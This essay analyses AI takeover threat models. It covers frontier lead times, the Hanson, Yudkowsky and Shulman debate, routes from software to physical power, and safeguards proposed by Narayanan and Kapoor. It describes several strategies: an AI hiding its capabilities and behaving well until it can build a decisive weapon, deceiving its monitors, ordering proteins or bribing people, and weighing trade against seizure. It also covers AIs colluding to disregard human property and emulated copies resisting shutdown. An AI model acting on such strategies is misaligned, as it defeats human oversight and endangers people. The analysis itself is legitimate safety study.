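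Other comparisons give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October. The cybersecurity gap matters more for a takeover, since hacking is one way to gain computers without permission. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

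Public scores may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or choose methods that happen to suit those questions.

These figures don't measure the leader's advantage over its nearest rival. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models score about the same on Epoch's index, so by that measure neither has much of a lead. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a company used each new model for three months before releasing it, its real lead over Kimi would be about six months.

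One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The weaker developer has to ask the stronger model many questions but doesn't need to know how it works. Epoch AI names distillation and talent as possible ways for Chinese and open-model companies to compete with the leaders. Distillation supports Hanson's view that innovations leak, but it requires access to the stronger model. A company could prevent distillation by keeping its best AI for its own research, though its staff could still leave for a rival and spies could still steal its files.

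### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader

2^(L/D)

times as capable as a rival on the same path. The next table takes a lead of three months, or 13 weeks. Its last column shows how short the lead would have to become to leave the leader only 1.8 times as capable.

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a three-month lead | Lead that gives a 1.8-fold advantage |
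|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3 months |
| 1 month | 8 times | 25 days |
| 2 weeks | 90 times | 12 days |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times | 6 days |

The top row uses METR's recent doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete. If the rival's AI could do 15-hour tasks, the leader's could do 27-hour ones. If task length doubled every two weeks instead, the leader's AI could do tasks of about 1,350 hours, or eight months of full-time work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly calculated that closed models, which led open ones by 4.4 months, could do tasks 1.74 times as long. That implies a doubling time of about 5.5 months. At METR's faster rate, the same lead would let closed models do tasks 2.3 times as long.

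Faster progress therefore makes a fixed lead far more valuable. Whether the lead would stay fixed depends on what causes the rival's delay. AI could greatly speed up figuring out and reproducing a competitor's method, which would shrink the lead towards the figures in the last column. It would do less to shorten the wait for a new data centre, and nothing to help a rival that doesn't know the method exists.

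The leader's advantage is also temporary if progress eventually levels off. A rival three months behind would reach the same level three months later, so the leader would have only those three months to turn its advantage into lasting control. Yudkowsky imagined a much faster race, in which emulated researchers run 10,000 times as fast as people and an hour's lead is worth more than a year of research. He didn't expect this particular future, and he accepted that if the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, a slight lead would give their makers no special advantage.

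### Copies with shared aims

A group that wants to keep its lead has to keep its secrets. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, argued that its ability to do so depends on whether its members believe in what they are doing. The United States had trouble keeping the atomic bomb project secret from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it was better at keeping the project secret from the Nazis.

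Shulman thought copying minds could solve this problem. The first project to produce affordable emulations could choose a few skilled people who shared an ideology and copy them millions of times. Millions of experts who began with exactly the same aims would then work in a field that had employed thousands with different loyalties. The project could test copies for loyalty and regularly replace them with earlier saved versions to keep their values from drifting. He expected a cartel with an "utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

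Hanson answered that twins fight and people with a common ideology split into factions. He thought companies would choose people to copy for their sanity and skill, and few such people would be fanatically loyal. Shulman replied with a difficulty for Hanson's own forecast, in which emulations would rent the computers they ran on and face eviction if they couldn't pay. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the work more cheaply, and the owners prepare to shut down every Alice. If the Alices accept this peacefully, their owners must have extraordinary control over them, and the same control could hold together an army. If they resist, human owners may lose their property.

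The dilemma is a good reply to Hanson because his peaceful economy and Shulman's takeover both depend on obedient copies. It does not rule out a middle case, in which copies obey ordinary laws but would refuse to help seize power.

Language models have made part of Shulman's argument more realistic, since a company can run huge numbers of identical copies without scanning anyone's brain. Identical copies can still pursue different goals, as when two copies of a model negotiate for opposing customers. But any hidden flaw in the model's values would exist in every copy, so using some copies to watch the others would provide less protection than it seems to.

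The two men also disagreed about whether owning the best AI researchers makes research cheaper. Suppose an hour of an AI researcher's work costs its owner $10 in computing, and customers would pay $100 for it. An owner who uses that hour for its own research gives up the $100 a rival would pay, so Hanson concluded that the owner has no special advantage. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that the owner could keep the design to itself while improving it further, so no rival could buy those hours at any price. Hanson's reasoning works for models on sale to everyone, but not for a better one that the owner keeps for its own research.

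### Factories and mail-order proteins

An AI that exists only as software needs a way to affect the physical world. Hanson argued in a 1999 essay that futurists exaggerate how independent new technologies will be. Modern factories buy parts, energy and skilled labour from all over the world. Large plants also tend to produce more cheaply, because output grows with their volume while the cost of machinery grows with surface area. By this rough rule, a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. He wrote that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needed undetected.

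Yudkowsky thought the owners of a modern computer sent back to 1950 probably couldn't take over the world, because they wouldn't have the factories to make more. He thought a machine that could build almost anything from atoms, including copies of itself, would remove this obstacle and be much more dangerous. But he acknowledged that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from outside. Several countries could therefore approach full self-replication at about the same time, and the others' existing weapons could deter whichever was slightly ahead.

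Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed more sharply about how an AI might begin. Laboratories already ordered custom proteins from outside suppliers, and Yudkowsky thought a clever enough AI could do the same without raising an alarm. Living cells contain general-purpose molecular machinery that can reproduce itself, and he saw no reason in principle why an AI couldn't start from there. Hanson was struck by how much intelligence this assumed, since a week-old program that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins would have to create an industry "more powerful than the entire rest of the world".

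Cells show that tiny machines can copy themselves, but designing useful new ones may still take many rounds of testing. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about human engineers when he criticised the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for assuming that failed parts always fail visibly and at once. He gave the difficulty of design and debugging as his main reason for thinking nanotechnology might arrive gradually. He expected a far more intelligent designer to need much less trial and error. Nobody knows how much less, and slow experiments would give rivals time to catch up.

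An AI wouldn't need its own factories if people worked for it. Yudkowsky expected an AI with strong social skills to find plausible excuses or bribes for almost anything it wanted done. Shulman described a project that sells books, music and games online without disclosing that emulations made them, then makes secret deals with a few billionaires who own computers. These methods need no new physics, but they become harder to keep secret as more people get involved.

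Shulman thought it more likely that a government would take over the project. The government could then give the AI a large share of the country's computers and control of its military robots. He thought such a state would be safe from rebellion by its own people, and that an attack from abroad would mean nuclear war, as it would today. Nuclear weapons would protect the state's rivals in the same way, at least until someone found a defence against those weapons. A state could therefore lock in control of its own population long before it could control the world.

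### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have nearly the same brains as people in prehistory but far more power, because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a more capable AI doesn't automatically become more powerful, and that people can limit what it can control. They suggest monitoring AI systems, giving each one only the access it needs and building in ways to shut it down. They also expect that people will trust an AI with important jobs only after it has proved reliable in minor ones.

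This makes decisions about access central to the problem, and people can influence those decisions. A brilliant AI that can only write reports can do far less directly than one that runs a power grid. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid AI that behaves unpredictably.

But their historical example can support the opposite conclusion. Humans gained power by inventing technology, and an AI that could invent faster than people might gain power the same way. The debate's participants also gave reasons to doubt that humans would keep control of access. An AI could break into computers or persuade someone to let it in. A company that expects a rival to give its AI more freedom may give its own AI more freedom first.

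An AI might also hide what it can do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI with an IQ of 200 that would need an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best plan is to behave well for a year. It would pass every minor test that Narayanan and Kapoor propose, because passing them serves its goal. According to the same post, Yudkowsky thinks slow adoption would offer little reassurance because a self-driving car needs regulators' approval before it can affect the economy, but an AI could seize power without approval.

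Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards would still make a takeover attempt harder, because the AI would have to deceive its monitors and get past several separate barriers. Rapid improvement is a bigger problem for their approach. If capability doubles every two weeks, tests on this month's AI reveal less about next month's, and a trial period that once covered a small improvement could cover a very large one.

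### Trade or seizure

An AI with the means to take over would also need a reason to do it. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI gets 10 units of whatever it values by sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 by taking over the universe. If its goals gave no weight to human welfare, it would take over.

In his example, the AI already has a decisive advantage and is sure to succeed. If it might fail and end up with nothing, an AI that cared only about the average outcome would attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success was above 1%. A cautious AI would want better odds. Suppose it values every tenfold increase equally, and failure would leave it with 1 unit. Trading is then worth one such increase and a successful takeover three, so the chance of success would have to be above one in three. Hanson said that humans cooperate partly because they dislike risk and because fighting destroys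 the resources they are fighting over. Both reasons could apply to an AI, but they become weaker as its lead grows. The example also assumes that the AI wants unlimited resources and has no loyalty to anyone, which developers hope to prevent through training.

Hanson worried more about people's expectations. If a powerful group believes that the winner of a technological race will take everything, it will stop sharing and prepare to fight, and its rivals will have to do the same. People could describe almost any new technology this way, so he wanted a strong argument before anyone described AI this way.

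Yudkowsky replied that whether a belief of this kind can bring about a takeover depends on how abrupt progress is. If progress is smooth enough, nobody pulls far ahead even when everyone keeps secrets. If it is somewhat steeper, a leader can break away, but only if people stop sharing. If there are sudden cliffs, one project could make a final discovery and take over even after sharing everything up to that day. He expected cliffs in AI. Progress so far has been fairly smooth, with leads of months and no clear sign of a cliff. But an AI whose capability doubled every week or two could create almost the same situation without a cliff, because a few weeks of secrecy would give a project a lead of several doublings.

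Governments may act on such fears long before they are justified. Miller described a prisoner's dilemma between the American and Chinese militaries. Both would prefer that everyone slow down and make AI safe, but each is better off taking risks whatever the other does. Shulman preferred to solve this with a treaty backed by inspections.

### When many AIs improve together

If leads stay small, the explosion is shared and no single AI or company gains control. Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles within one year. The post on his debate with Yudkowsky explains that such gradual change would give governments time to prepare and developers time to test weaker AIs. Political and economic competition would largely determine the outcome, with "no real locus of control".

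People could still lose out badly, because trade does not guarantee a living wage. Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, so a clerk may still find work when an AI can do the same job. But if the AI can do an hour of that work for ten cents' worth of computing, no employer would pay the clerk much more than ten cents an hour for it. Yudkowsky also pointed out that explaining something to a much weaker mind may take more effort than its help saves, as with humans and chimpanzees.

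Hanson expected people to live on what they owned. If the economy doubled every month and investments grew with it, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year, but someone with no savings would still have nothing. He thought emulations would leave human property alone, because taking it would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among emulations. Shulman doubted that legal ownership would protect a small, rich and comparatively weak minority, and noted that most genocides in the previous hundred years had targeted disproportionately prosperous groups. AIs could also agree to respect one another's property but not that of humans. Yudkowsky described a similar outcome, in which many AIs improve at the same pace, reach a compromise among themselves and use up everything people need to survive.

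Leaks can also spread dangerous abilities before AI reaches that level. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 had hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It also judged that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer enforce limits on its use or recall it.

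A later version, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI. Browser makers could deliver fixes faster and use the same models to help find flaws first, but no single company could stop the attacks by switching off its own AI.
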